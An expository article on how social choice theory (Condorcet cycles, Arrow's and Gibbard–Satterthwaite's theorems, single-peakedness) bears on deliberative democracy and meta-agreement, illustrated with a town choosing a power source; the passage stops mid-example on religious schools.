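# Social choice theory, deliberative democracy and Deliberative Polling

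## Why do social choice theory and deliberative democracy seem to conflict?

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can combine its members' votes, preferences or judgements into a single decision. Two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, founded the field, and it took its modern form in 1951, when the American economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem on the limits of all such methods. Deliberative democracy is a family of views in political philosophy which hold that democratic decisions get their legitimacy from informed discussion among equals, not just from counting votes. Much of its practical work takes place in mini-publics, randomly selected groups of citizens who meet to discuss an issue. In one kind, the Deliberative Poll, organisers survey the participants before and after they read balanced material, talk in small groups and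 question experts.

The two traditions developed largely separately. *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (List 2017) dates the dialogue between them to the 1990s and notes that writing on deliberation tends to be optimistic, while social choice theory centres on paradoxes and impossibility results. The disagreement is also substantive. If no voting method can reliably express what a group wants, a democracy that deliberates first still faces that problem when it votes. But a theory that takes preferences as fixed has the wrong starting point if discussion ought to shape what people want.

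### Condorcet's cycle

In social choice theory, a profile is the list of all group members' rankings of the options. An aggregation rule turns any admissible profile into a group decision or ranking. Majority rule is an aggregation rule, and so is a dictatorship, in which the output always matches one fixed person's ranking.

With only two options, majority rule is hard to fault. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that it is the only rule that accepts every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds positively when people switch their votes. The trouble begins with a third option. Suppose a town has to choose a power source, and its voters fall into three equal blocs:

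| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal bloc | coal | gas | wind |
| Gas bloc | gas | wind | coal |
| Wind bloc | wind | coal | gas |

The coal and wind blocs prefer coal to gas, so coal beats gas by two thirds to one third. The coal and gas blocs prefer gas to wind, so gas beats wind by the same margin. The gas and wind blocs prefer wind to coal, so wind beats coal, although the first two results would lead one to expect the opposite. These majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, so the town has no Condorcet winner (an option that no other option beats in a head-to-head majority vote).

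Now suppose the council takes the options two at a time and drops the loser. If it starts with coal against gas, coal wins and then loses to wind. If it starts with gas against wind, gas wins and then loses to coal. If it starts with wind against coal, wind wins and then loses to gas. The option that enters last always wins, so whoever writes the agenda chooses the power source without changing anyone's mind.

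Ingham (2013) points out in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* that a cycle in people's preferences does not imply that the group will keep changing policy. The town may build a wind farm and keep it for forty years. The difficulty is that two thirds of its voters would rather have had gas the whole time. Requiring larger majorities does not prevent this problem. Ingham notes that when there are as many options as people, it can happen that, whatever the group picks, all but one person would have preferred the same alternative.

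The economist James Buchanan criticised Arrow for applying a standard of individual rationality to groups. A person who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to coconuts and coconuts to apples looks irrational, but it is less clear why a group's preferences should form a ranking without cycles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), Arrow later answered that such a ranking makes the final choice independent of the path the group took to reach it. In the power-source vote, the choice depends on that path.

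### Arrow's theorem

One might blame majority rule and look for something better. Arrow's innovation was to stop examining voting methods one by one. He wrote down conditions that any acceptable method should meet and asked which methods meet them. There are five:

| Condition | What it demands | What a group loses by dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every possible profile. | The rule fails for some patterns of disagreement. |
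| Collective rationality | The output is a complete ranking with no cycles. | The group may have gaps in its ranking, or a cycle. |
| Pareto principle | If everyone prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y. | The group sometimes overrules a unanimous preference. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of x against y depends only on how members rank x against y. | A change of opinion about some third option can reverse x and y, and voters may gain by misreporting their preferences. |
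| Non-dictatorship | No single person's preferences always prevail. | The rule is undemocratic. |

Arrow proved that with more than two options no aggregation rule meets all five. With two options, majority rule does.

The town's cycle gives the intuition. Call a set of people decisive if the group must rank one option above another whenever everyone in the set does, whatever others think. By the Pareto principle, the whole town is decisive. Suppose the coal and wind blocs together are also decisive, as they are under majority rule. Both prefer coal to gas, so the town must rank coal above gas. If the town also ranks coal above wind, the coal bloc prevails against everyone else, because only that bloc prefers coal to wind. If the town doesn't, wind ranks at least level with coal, so a ranking without cycles must put wind above gas, which only the wind bloc wants. Either way, one bloc prevails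 over the other two combined.

Under independence, the verdict on a pair can depend only on how people rank that pair, so the winning bloc will win again whenever the same people take the same sides on that pair. A short further argument, using the Pareto principle, extends the bloc's power to every pair. Any decisive set of two or more people therefore contains a smaller decisive set. Universal domain requires the rule to handle whatever profiles the argument needs, so we can keep dividing the winning bloc and repeating the argument until the decisive set contains only one person, who is a dictator. Majority rule avoids dictatorship only because it gives up collective rationality and produces the cycle.

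Theorists have tried relaxing each condition, and some relaxations help very little. One relaxation lets the group's ties be intransitive but still requires its strict preferences to be transitive, so that a group which prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that, with Arrow's other conditions in place, the only rules this allows are oligarchies in which every member of some fixed set holds a veto. Independence looks like a better condition to relax, because the case for it is weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection to it by the political theorist Gerry Mackie, which uses the American presidential election of 2000. Independence rightly excludes voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln from the electorate's ranking of George W. Bush and Al Gore, but it also excludes their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot.

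Most familiar methods that ask voters for rankings do violate independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* illustrates the drawback with the Borda count, under which each voter's ranking of four options gives four points to the first, three to the second, two to the third and one to the last. Fifteen people vote on x, y, z and w. Option z wins with 52 points, and x comes second with 51. One voter's true ranking is y, x, z, w, so this voter prefers x to z. By submitting the false ranking x, y, w, z, the voter raises x to 52 points and lowers z to 51, and x wins. No voter, including this one, has changed their ranking of x against z, yet the group's order of x and z has reversed.

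### Strategic voting

A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. The Borda count is not strategy-proof, and neither are many other rules. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, confirmed a conjecture that no significant voting system without an element of chance can rule out strategic voting, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite published a proof in 1975. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers every rule that accepts all profiles, always selects a single winner, and lets each of at least three options win under some profile. Such a rule is strategy-proof only if it is a dictatorship.

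The link with Arrow is the independence condition. The dishonest Borda voter succeeds because the places of y and w on a ballot affect the contest between x and z. To prevent all such manipulation, a rule has to decide between any two options using only people's rankings of those two. That is more or less what independence requires, and Arrow's argument then leads to a dictator. Gibbard's theorem excludes rules that involve chance because they can avoid this problem. If the town drew one ballot at random and adopted its first choice, nobody would have a reason to lie, but few people would want to choose a power station this way.

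The theorem shows that opportunities to manipulate exist, not that people use them. A manipulator needs to know a good deal about how others will vote, and under some voting rules it is prohibitively hard to calculate how to manipulate the result.

These results, including those about strategic voting, do not depend on a bleak view of human motives. Social choice theory studies aggregation, whereas rational choice theory studies individually rational behaviour and its collective consequences, often assuming that people pursue their own interests. List stresses that social choice theory does not need rational choice theory's assumptions. The wind bloc may care only about future generations and the coal bloc only about its neighbours' jobs, and the cycle will be the same. A public-spirited voter can also have reason to submit a false ranking, if it gets the town a policy that the voter thinks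 is better for everyone. People confuse the two theories partly because the political scientists who did most to bring these results into debates about democracy often assumed self-interest too.

### Riker's conclusion

The most influential of them was the American political scientist William Riker, author of *Liberalism against Populism* (1982). Riker used "populism" in an unusual sense. *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless*, the Cato Institute's review of the book, gives its two propositions as that the will of the people ought to be government policy and that the people are free when their wishes are law. Much of what is usually called democratic theory is populist by this definition.

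In *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, Mackie (2009) separates several strands of Riker's case against populism. Any rule that compares options in pairs can produce cycles, in which case the agenda may determine the outcome. Voters may misreport their preferences, which makes the tally an unreliable record of what they want. Different rules can also choose different winners from the same preferences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of voters rank the options x, y, z, another 33% rank them y, z, x, and the remaining 33% rank them z, y, x. Option x wins under plurality rule because it has the most first places, although two thirds of voters put it last. Head-to-head majority votes choose y. Riker thought it was empty to ask which of the two the people wanted, because an observer who sees only the result cannot infer a meaningful popular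 will from it. In a line that Ingham quotes, he says populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty." His argument still leaves room for the more modest view he called liberalism, on which elections are valuable because they allow voters to remove officials, whether or not the voters' verdict has any deeper meaning.

A critic might object that theorems about what is possible don't support so strong a conclusion. Arrow proved that no voting rule meets his conditions for every possible set of preferences, but many sets of preferences cause no difficulty. If nine tenths of the town put wind first among the three power sources, then majority rule, plurality rule and the Borda count all choose wind, and no theorem gives a reason to doubt what the town prefers. The strength of Riker's conclusion therefore depends on how often real preferences form cycles, and Mackie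 argues that they seldom do. Ingham thinks that reply is overconfident and instead disputes Riker's inference from the paradoxes. In his view, the paradoxes are a problem for theories in which governments are supposed to respond to citizens' preferences, because "responsive" has no clear meaning when, for every option, a majority prefers another. They are much less of a problem for direct democracy, where citizens decide policy themselves.

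Most social choice theorists have also moved away from Riker's reading. The economist Amartya Sen took Arrow's theorem to show that rankings alone carry too little information, since they omit how strongly people feel and how one person's gain compares with another's loss. List draws the lesson, which he considers hard to contest, that no single aggregation rule is best for all purposes. That still undermines the view of democracy in which the people always have a definite will and a neutral procedure merely reveals it.

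### The deliberative ideal

Mackie suggests that many theorists turned to deliberation when they did partly because they reasoned that if democracy is good and voting is arbitrary, something else must make democracy good. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas published *The Theory of Communicative Action* in 1981, and English translations followed in 1984 and 1987, as Riker's book was becoming orthodoxy in American political science. Habermas's standard was an "ideal speech situation", a discussion free of power in which only the better argument carries weight. The American philosopher Joshua Cohen gave the idea a democratic form in 1989, arguing that outcomes are legitimate if they could be the object of free and reasoned agreement among equals. His ideal discussion aims at consensus, but he allowed that it may have to end in a majority vote.

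Jon Elster's *The Market and the Forum* (1986) gives the clearest account of how this ideal conflicts with social choice theory. Elster argues that the theory confuses the behaviour of shoppers, who may buy whatever they like because their purchases affect mainly themselves, with that of citizens, who choose for other people too. Those people can object if a citizen's choice rests on spite or on a preference produced by deprivation. Elster's example is the fox who decides that the grapes out of reach are sour. By its own ranking, the fox loses nothing if it is denied the grapes, but that hardly justifies denying them. On this view, an aggregation rule that met all of Arrow's conditions would still be a poor way to achieve justice if it took people's preferences as given.

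Elster then describes the hope that discussion would make voting unnecessary, in what he admits is a somewhat stylised version of Habermas. The first premise is that people in public debate cannot argue for a policy just because it benefits them, so they have to appeal to the common good. The second is that people who keep making such appeals will eventually come to mean them. Shared wants would replace private ones, and there would be nothing to aggregate, because "a rational discussion would tend to produce unanimous preferences." If the whole town came to rank wind above gas above coal, there would be no cycle, no way to change the result by controlling the agenda, and no reason for anyone to lie.

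Later writers often quote this passage as Elster's own view, but he raises seven objections to it. The decisive one in practice is that time for discussion is always limited, and often shortest when the matter is most important. When time runs out, people will still disagree and will need some way to aggregate their preferences, so discussion can supplement aggregation but never replace it. Elster also doubts that unlimited time would be enough to produce agreement, since people may hold different ultimate values. He distrusts unanimity when it does appear, because people drift towards the majority, and he would have more confidence in a decision that a minority had voted against. Appealing to the common good may not make anyone's motives less selfish either, since a group that stands to profit from a policy can sincerely adopt whichever economic theory makes that policy look best for everybody.

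Few deliberative democrats now expect unanimity. Very few organisations decide by pure consensus (the Quakers are the usual example), and most designers of mini-publics do not aim for it. Fishkin and Mansbridge (2017), in *Introduction*, observe that larger mini-publics typically end with a vote or a confidential questionnaire, which almost always reveals a majority and a minority. They consider it essential that participants weigh competing arguments, with good information, in a civil and diverse group.

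### Three models of decision

It helps to define deliberation without assuming its results. List defines it as a procedure, usually before a decision, designed to promote substantive, balanced and civil discussion. Substantive discussion is about the options and the reasons for and against them, and can include personal stories. Balanced discussion includes different perspectives, and civil discussion is respectful. This definition is far less demanding than Habermas's ideal speech situation. It covers how the discussion is set up, not how people behave in it, so participants may be partly self-interested and a well-designed meeting can still go badly. Researchers can then investigate whether deliberation produces agreement, which a stricter definition might have made true by definition.

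List distinguishes three models of how a group decides. In the pure aggregative model, people vote on the preferences they already have. In the pure deliberative model, they talk until they reach a consensus or a compromise, without voting. In the mixed model, they talk, possibly change their minds, and then vote.

Deliberative democrats reject the first model, and the failure of unanimity makes the second unrealistic. That leaves the mixed model, which most mini-publics also use. But the mixed model does not resolve the conflict by itself, because the rankings people hold after discussion are still a profile, and Arrow's theorem still applies to them. If the town talks for a weekend and is still split into the same three blocs, its vote will cycle as it would have before the discussion, even if people are better informed and on better terms.

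Discussion could even make matters worse by raising new options and new reasons to disagree. The political theorist David van Mill argued that very open discussion may leave preferences too varied for a stable decision, while rules strict enough to guarantee stability may take away the freedom and equality that were supposed to make the decision legitimate. Riker himself conceded that debate could solve the problem in principle. If it gave voters a common view of the dimension on which they disagreed, so that their preferences became "single-peaked", majority voting would yield a consistent ranking. He expected this to happen only on minor issues.

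## How could discussion prevent voting paradoxes without producing agreement?

Suppose the town talks about its power supply for a weekend and nobody changes their favourite. The only difference afterwards is that the wind bloc, which used to put gas last, now puts coal last:

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal bloc | coal | gas | wind |
| Gas bloc | gas | wind | coal |
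| Wind bloc | wind | gas | coal |

Gas now beats coal, because the gas and wind blocs prefer it, and it beats wind, because the coal and gas blocs prefer it. Wind beats coal, so there is no longer a cycle, and gas wins whatever order the council takes the votes in. Yet each bloc still has a different favourite, and two thirds of the town would have preferred another option. Riker had this effect in mind when he conceded that debate could solve the problem in principle.

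### Black's theorem

The wind bloc's change of mind made the profile single-peaked, a condition that the Scottish economist Duncan Black described in 1948. A profile is single-peaked if the options can be lined up so that each person likes them less and less moving away from their favourite in either direction. Theorists call such a line a structuring dimension, and here it runs coal, gas, wind. The coal bloc likes the options less from left to right, the wind bloc likes them less from right to left, and the gas bloc likes both ends less than the middle. The gas bloc could rank either coal or wind second, because the condition doesn't restrict how people whose favourite is in the middle compare the two ends.

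The name "single-peaked" comes from drawing a voter's preferences as a curve above the line of options, higher where the voter likes an option more. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) gives an equivalent test: the curve has no valley. Before the discussion, the wind bloc's curve had a valley at gas, which the bloc liked less than coal on one side and wind on the other. Reordering the options would not have helped, because with three options the middle one must be nobody's last choice, and in Condorcet's cycle every option is somebody's last choice.

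Some issues have this structure almost by nature. *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains* (2026) gives tax rates as an example. Someone who thinks 30% is right will usually prefer 35% to 50%, and 25% to 10%. Other issues have no obvious line along which to order the options, and the condition is harder to meet as the number of options grows. On a given line, four of the six possible rankings of three options are single-peaked, but only 16 of the 120 rankings of five options are.

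Black proved that majority voting works well on such profiles, and the argument is short. Take an odd number of voters and line them up by their favourites. The median voter has as many people on the left as on the right. Now set the median voter's favourite against any rival to its left. The median voter prefers the favourite, and so does everyone further right, because for each of them the rival lies further away in the same direction. The median voter and everyone to the right make up more than half the group, so the rival loses. A rival on the right loses for the mirror-image reason. The median voter's favourite is therefore a Condorcet winner. (With an even number of voters there can be ties.)

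The same argument gives a complete ranking. Once the winner is removed, the remaining options still lie on a line along which each person's preferences have a single peak, so one of them beats all the others and comes second. Repeating this ranks every option, so no cycle can arise. If we replace Arrow's universal domain with the weaker requirement that the rule work for every single-peaked profile, majority rule meets all his other conditions.

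*Two Concepts of Agreement* (List 2002) cites studies from around 1970 in which majority preferences were likely to be consistent even if only 75% of people, or fewer, had preferences that fitted a common ordering of the options. A group's proximity to single-peakedness, S, is the largest share of its members whose preferences fit one such ordering. Researchers can measure S before and after a discussion.

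### Moulin's theorem

Single-peakedness also helps prevent strategic voting, as the French economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980. If five councillors want tax rates of 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and the council adopts the median of the rates they name, honest votes produce a rate of 20%. The councillor who wants 40% gains nothing by naming 90%, because the median stays at 20%. Naming 12% would lower the median to 15%, which this councillor likes even less. Nobody can move the median towards their own favourite by lying. If the council used the average instead, honest votes would produce 23%, and naming 90% instead of 40% would raise the result to 33%.

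Moulin's result does not contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which covers only rules that accept every combination of rankings. His result is about rules that accept only single-peaked rankings, so the restriction has to apply to the ballots people can cast as well as to their actual preferences.

Suppose that after its weekend of talk the town votes in rounds, first coal against gas and then the winner against wind. If everyone votes sincerely, gas wins. But if the wind bloc votes for coal in the first round, coal beats gas and then loses to wind. The wind bloc's true preferences are single-peaked, but it gains by voting as if it ranked gas last, which would not be. The coal bloc can prevent this by voting for gas in the first round, since it prefers gas to wind. Mackie states more generally that under head-to-head majority voting, misrepresentation succeeds only if there is a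 cycle or if one side fails to respond strategically to the other. If the town wanted people to vote honestly, and not just to counter each other's strategic votes, it would do better to agree on how the options are ordered along a line, ask everyone for their favourite position on it, and take the median.

### Agreeing on the question

Black and Moulin proved results about single-peaked preferences but did not explain how preferences become single-peaked. The British political theorist David Miller proposed that discussion could make them so. Miller (1992), in *Deliberative democracy and social choice*, contrasts a "liberal" democracy, which aggregates the preferences people already have, with a deliberative one, in which open discussion leads to an agreed judgement on policy. Many people thought that arbitrary decision rules and strategic voting were problems for both. Miller replied that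 deliberative democracy is less vulnerable, because discussion tends to produce single-peaked preferences and because a deliberating group may be able to choose a decision rule to suit the issue.

The choice of voting rule still matters when cycles disappear. In the previous section's example, plurality rule elected x although y won the head-to-head votes, and preferences were already single-peaked on the line x, y, z. List notes that Jack Knight and James Johnson, who in 1994 made an argument related to Miller's, were among those who distinguished the instability of majority cycles from the ambiguity that arises when different rules give different results. Single-peaked preferences remove the instability but only reduce the ambiguity. They supply a Condorcet winner that a group has good reason to choose, but plurality rule may still fail to elect it.

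The terms used in this line of thought come from List's 2002 paper. People have substantive agreement to the extent that they agree on which option is best or on how to rank the options. They have meta-agreement if they agree on what the dispute is about and where the options lie on that issue dimension, even if they disagree about which is best. List thought that deliberative democrats had put too much emphasis on substantive agreement and should pay more attention to meta-agreement.

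One reason, which Elster had also given, is that substantive agreement is hard to get. The other is that getting closer to unanimity, without reaching it, is a rather unreliable way to avoid cycles. The social choice theorist William Gehrlein developed measures of how alike a group's rankings are and found that cycles become less likely as rankings become more alike, but that the connection is much weaker than one might hope. An example that Mackie uses for another purpose illustrates this. Among 99 voters, 49 rank three options z, x, y, another 49 rank them y, z, x, and one ranks them x, y, z. All but one prefer z to x, yet x beats y and y beats z, each by 50 votes to 49, so the group has a cycle. In the town after its discussion, by contrast, the coal and wind blocs rank the options in exactly opposite orders, and the vote gives a clear result.

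Meta-agreement differs from single-peakedness, however. A structuring dimension is any line that fits people's rankings, whatever it may mean. An issue dimension is the consideration people use to compare the options, such as cost against environmental harm. People who share an issue dimension may well end up with single-peaked preferences, but a profile can also be single-peaked by chance, with everyone thinking about something different. Mathematically, the town's vote has the same result in both cases.

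### Three steps to a single peak

How would talking about power stations get people onto one line? List breaks the hypothesis into three parts, each of which has to hold. He also suggests, as a deliberate simplification, that each part raises a different sort of question:

| What discussion has to achieve | Sort of question | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| People identify a single issue dimension. | Normative | The dispute is about cheap power against clean air. |
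| They agree where the options lie on it. | Factual | Coal is cheapest and dirtiest, wind is cleanest and dearest, and gas is in between. |
| Each person settles on a favourite position and likes options less the further they are from it. | Rationality | Someone who most wants clean air ranks wind first, gas second and coal last. |

Information helps most in the middle row. Suppose the wind bloc originally put gas last because its members believed that leaking pipelines made gas dirtier than coal. They were clear about their values, and their ranking had a single peak on their own line, which ran from gas through coal to wind. The cycle arose because the other blocs had a different line. If an engineer persuades everyone that this town's gas supply would be cleaner than coal, the wind bloc moves gas to the middle of its ranking and the cycle ends.

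But perhaps the wind bloc ranked gas last because its members cared about imports, since the town would have to buy its gas from abroad but could dig its own coal. Then they might accept everything the engineer says about emissions and still rank gas last. To change their ranking, discussion would have to convince them that the decision is not about imports, which is a disagreement about values. List considers agreement on what the decision is about a much more demanding requirement in many cases. Appeals to the public interest may not settle the matter, because people can sincerely disagree about what the public interest is. He expects even traditional rational choice theorists to find the other two parts fairly easy to accept, and quotes the economist Dennis Mueller, who thought single-peakedness a mild assumption for an issue with one dimension: "What is implausible is the assumption that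 the issue space is one dimensional".

The last row may also be harder than List's label suggests, because a person can have good reasons for preferring both ends of a scale to the middle. Someone may want the town to build a proper tram network or no trams at all, because they think a single short line would cost a lot and take hardly anyone to work. That preference has two peaks on a scale from no trams to many. One could answer that this person is really using a different dimension, such as value for money, but then the difficulty moves back to the choice of dimension, where List thought most of it lay.

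List's *Democracy, deliberation, and voting* hypothesizes that discussion leads to a shared understanding of a decision problem, and says that this hypothesis, "if true", opens an escape from several impossibility results. Others have been less cautious, and Rafiee Rad and Roy, in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, describe the route from meta-agreement to single-peaked profiles as the received view, though they think it needs qualifying. There is a separate dispute over whether pluralism is desirable when people disagree even about what the question is.

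### Dryzek and List's reconciliation

Miller's argument mainly concerned the shape of people's preferences and the choice of a rule. John Dryzek, a political theorist, and List aimed to be more systematic in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy* (2003). They revisited the theorems of Arrow and of Gibbard and Satterthwaite, identified conditions under which meaningful democratic decisions are possible, and argued that deliberation can promote those conditions. They concluded that social choice theory shows that democracy "must have a deliberative aspect", not that democracy is impossible.

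Their argument begins with four ways, summarised by Mackie, in which deliberation may affect people. The informational effect is that people encounter new facts and perspectives. The argumentative effect is that they notice new arguments, hidden assumptions and inconsistencies in their thinking. The reflective effect is that they examine their preferences because they know they will have to justify them to others. The social effect is that, by talking and listening, they come to see how they are connected to the rest of the group.

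Dryzek and List then connect these effects to the theorems through a series of conditional claims. Each claim is that if deliberation changes people in a certain way, then, by the logic of social choice theory, a meaningful collective decision becomes more likely. Mackie thinks the claims are almost entirely true. But whether deliberation changes people in these ways is an empirical matter, and he gives an example of how discussion could have the opposite effect. Everyone in a group wants to end a failing war. As they talk, they find out that one is a pacifist, another thinks only about national advantage, and a third wants the troops for a new conquest. They may then cooperate less well than before they knew each other's reasons.

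#### Universal domain

Arrow required a voting rule to work for every possible profile of preferences. Dryzek and List propose relaxing this requirement through single-peakedness. If deliberation leads people to arrange the options along the same line, and each person likes options less the further they are from their favourite in either direction, the profiles that produce cycles under majority rule no longer arise.

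One objection is that this makes democracy depend on luck. Universal domain is a safeguard against whatever preferences people turn out to have, much as a house should be designed to withstand bad weather. List had already answered this objection in 2002, pointing out that no house survives every possible earthquake and that British builders don't need to follow Californian standards. He argued that the safeguards needed depend on how likely the dangerous circumstances are, and that a society can make them less likely by having people deliberate before they vote. This seems right as far as it goes, but it changes what defenders of majority rule are claiming. Arrow's theorem still holds, and whether majority rule is safe to use now depends on facts about the group that uses it.

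The economist Jonathan Aldred raised a different difficulty, among others, in a comment with the same main title, *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy* (2004): single-peakedness is a very demanding condition, and many issues do not reduce to one dimension. List replies that weaker conditions are enough to rule out cycles. Amartya Sen showed in 1966 that there can be no cycle if every set of three options includes one that nobody ranks first, or that nobody ranks second, or that nobody ranks last. Suppose some people in the town rank nuclear power above both gas and wind, while everyone else ranks it below both. Their preferences may not all fit on one line. But nuclear power beats both rivals if its supporters are a majority and loses to both if they are a minority, so it can never be part of a cycle. Scott Feld and Bernard Grofman found another condition, under which the majority's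 preferences are single-peaked even though many individuals' preferences don't fit the same line.

This answers Aldred's mathematical objection but weakens the case for deliberation. Discussion is supposed to produce single-peakedness by helping people work out what they are arguing about and place the options accordingly. List admits that it is harder to think of a similar mechanism for the weaker conditions, and suggests that this is why deliberative democrats have concentrated on single-peakedness. If majority preferences stop cycling because nobody happens to rank nuclear power second, it isn't obvious that deliberation is the reason.

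#### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The Borda count never produces a cycle, but it breaks the independence condition, so people can change the outcome by adding options. Suppose five people are choosing between a library and a park, and three prefer the library. With two points for first place and one for second, the library wins by 8 points to 7. The park's supporters then propose a swimming pool. The library's supporters rank it last, while the park's supporters rank it second, above the library. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, the park wins by 12 points to 11, although the pool is nobody's favourite and nobody has changed their mind about the library and the park.

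Dryzek and List suggest that deliberation could lead people to agree on the list of options before they vote. Nobody could then manipulate the outcome by adding an option, such as a swimming pool, and the group could relax the independence condition and use the Borda count.

Arrow's independence condition is a separate concern from the effect of adding options, because it applies even when the list of options stays the same. The dishonest Borda voter in the previous section changed the winner without adding anything to the ballot, so an agreement about the list would not have prevented that. Mackie makes the related complaint that Arrow and his followers defend independence mainly because they think social choice should proceed by comparing two options at a time, and rarely as a protection against added options. The Borda count does not proceed that way even over an agreed list. Mackie would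 give up the requirement to compare options in pairs, which he calls a dogma.

Aldred also criticised Dryzek and List's treatment of independence. In their reply, *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy* (2004), they granted that he had found an ambiguity in their exposition. Of their proposals, the one on independence depends most on other conditions. Agreement on the options makes the Borda count safer, but voters must also rank those options honestly.

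Aldred agreed with Dryzek and List that much of the apparent tension between social choice theory and deliberative democracy was illusory and came from mistaking rational choice theory for social choice theory. But Dryzek and List feared that the way he described the overall terms of the reconciliation would give deliberative democrats "a bad excuse to dismiss social choice theory altogether".

#### Rankings as the only input

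Arrow also assumed that people submit only rankings, an assumption Sen objected to. List describes how social choice theorists have avoided the impossibility results by allowing richer inputs, such as ratings or numerical measures of how well off each option would make people.

Richer inputs, such as ratings, create a new problem because one person's eight out of ten may be another's five. Discussion might help through its informational and social effects. A voter who has listened to a miner describe losing a job and a parent describe a child's asthma has a better basis for comparing the two losses than a voter who has seen only their ballots. Discussion could therefore partly supply the comparisons between people that Sen thought Arrow's framework left out. This hope is reasonable, but no theorem supports it, and people have a reason to exaggerate their losses if they know the group will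 weigh them.

Dryzek and List also consider breaking a dispute into parts. If deliberation reveals that people disagree along several dimensions, the group can vote on one dimension at a time. Mackie objects that this may not require deliberation, since a parliamentary rule that lets any member demand a separate vote on each part of a motion might do the same.

Separate votes also have a drawback. Suppose one councillor wants a bus line, another wants a swimming pool, and a third wants to spend nothing. The first two each care more about getting their own project than about stopping the other. If the council votes on the projects separately, each loses two to one. But the first two councillors would rather have both projects than neither, so a combined package would beat doing nothing. The bus line alone would beat the package, because its supporter and the councillor who wants to spend as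 little as possible would both vote for it. And doing nothing would beat the bus line alone. The options therefore form a cycle, which separate votes avoid only because the council never compares the packages directly. Dryzek and List suggest other ways deliberation could help in such cases. It may show that people rank some dimensions above others, make people honest enough to trade votes reliably, or lead them to invent an option that everyone can live with.

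#### Strategic voting

Deliberation might make strategic voting less of a threat in two ways. It could make preferences single-peaked, in which case nobody gains by lying under a suitable voting rule. It could also make people more truthful, so that they may not lie even when they could gain from it.

Mackie doubts that truthfulness is enough, since strategic voting need not involve deception. In 1957 the US Congress considered President Eisenhower's bill to fund schools, along with an amendment, associated with the congressman Adam Clayton Powell, that would have tied the money to desegregation. Some Democrats who supported desegregation said publicly that they were voting against the amendment strategically, in the hope of getting the school funding passed. They were already open about what they wanted, so more honesty in the debate would have changed nothing. Whether people have reason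 to be honest during discussion is a further problem, studied in formal models of deliberation.

Dryzek and List's remaining claim is about what justifies democracy, not how to fix a voting rule. They use social choice terms to restate the idea that a democratic arrangement is justified if people would agree to it under the right conditions.

### Stability and freedom

Van Mill's 1996 challenge was to find rules of discussion that produce stability without destroying people's freedom and equality. His later book, *Deliberation, social choice and absolutist democracy*, has a chapter on ways around Arrow's theorem, including a section on limiting participation.

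Curato, Dryzek and colleagues (2017), in *Twelve Key Findings in Deliberative Democracy Research*, describe two ways to achieve stability without a dictator. One is what the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle called "structure-induced equilibrium", in which formal rules and informal understandings limit who can control the agenda or change the order of the votes. The other is deliberation, which they say can lead people to agree not to introduce options that would destabilise the process, and can bring their preferences onto a single dimension. If they are right, van Mill's dilemma is less severe than it looks. The wind bloc, for example, put coal last because its members were persuaded by an engineer's evidence, without anyone ordering them to.

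But Black's theorem applies to people's rankings regardless of how they formed them. Suppose the organisers of the town's weekend had handed out a briefing that compared the three power sources only by their emissions. Most people might then have placed gas between coal and wind before anyone had spoken, and those who cared about imports might never have had a chance to say so. The vote would have been just as stable. List mentions that participants might also copy the preferences of opinion leaders whose preferences are single-peaked. A single-peaked profile is therefore no evidence by itself that people have reasoned together freely. To answer van Mill, one would also have to know who chose the dimension and whether anyone could have challenged it.

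Curato and colleagues overstate the argument when they write that Miller, and later Dryzek and List, "demonstrated formally" that deliberation can have these effects. Black proved that single-peaked preferences give a Condorcet winner, and Moulin proved that certain voting rules are then strategy-proof. Nobody has proved that discussion makes preferences single-peaked, and these theorems could not establish it because they do not model discussion. Van Mill thought that open discussion might fail to do it. Mackie doubts that deliberation is needed to prevent cycles, but finds it almost certain that discussion generally narrows the range of preferences. The disagreement is about how people behave, and the best evidence so far comes from Deliberative Polls, where preferences have tended to move closer to single-peakedness.

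## Is agreement on what a dispute is about realistic, and is it needed?

Meta-agreement attracted deliberative democrats because it seemed less demanding than agreement on what to do. In *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, Ottonelli and Porello (2012) argue that it may be more demanding. They accept that discussion can change people's preferences and can even make them single-peaked. But they doubt that meta-agreement explains how this happens, or that it is desirable in a diverse society.

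### The hidden assumptions

Their example is a dispute over religious schools with three options: ban them, allow private ones, or pay for them with public money. One person ranks the options in that order and an opponent ranks them in reverse. Both think the dispute is about how widely available religious education should be, so they share an issue dimension, which orders the options from least availability to most. The same ordering would also fit if one of them were really thinking about the influence of the clergy.

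Black's theorem requires only a shared ordering of the options. List's three steps are supposed to explain how people get from a shared meaning to that ordering, but Ottonelli and Porello find unstated assumptions in each step.

The first step is to identify a common issue dimension. If everyone agrees that only security matters, and agrees on how secure each option is, they will all rank the options identically, which is substantive agreement. To share a dimension and still disagree, people need two opposed values, one at each end of the dimension. Hardly anyone argues in public for "the least productive option", but many argue for a fairer one. The group therefore has to agree that productivity and fairness are the values at stake, and that arguments for one count against the other.

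In the second step, people agree on where each option lies on the chosen dimension. The options form a single line only if one option is more productive than another exactly when it is less fair. People must also mean the same thing by "fair" and agree on what each policy would do. List thought choosing the dimension was usually harder than this second step. Ottonelli and Porello answer that many political debates are about how to achieve goals everyone already shares.

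We can extend the schools example to see how much depends on shared meanings. Suppose everyone agrees that the issue is fairness, but three equal groups understand it differently:
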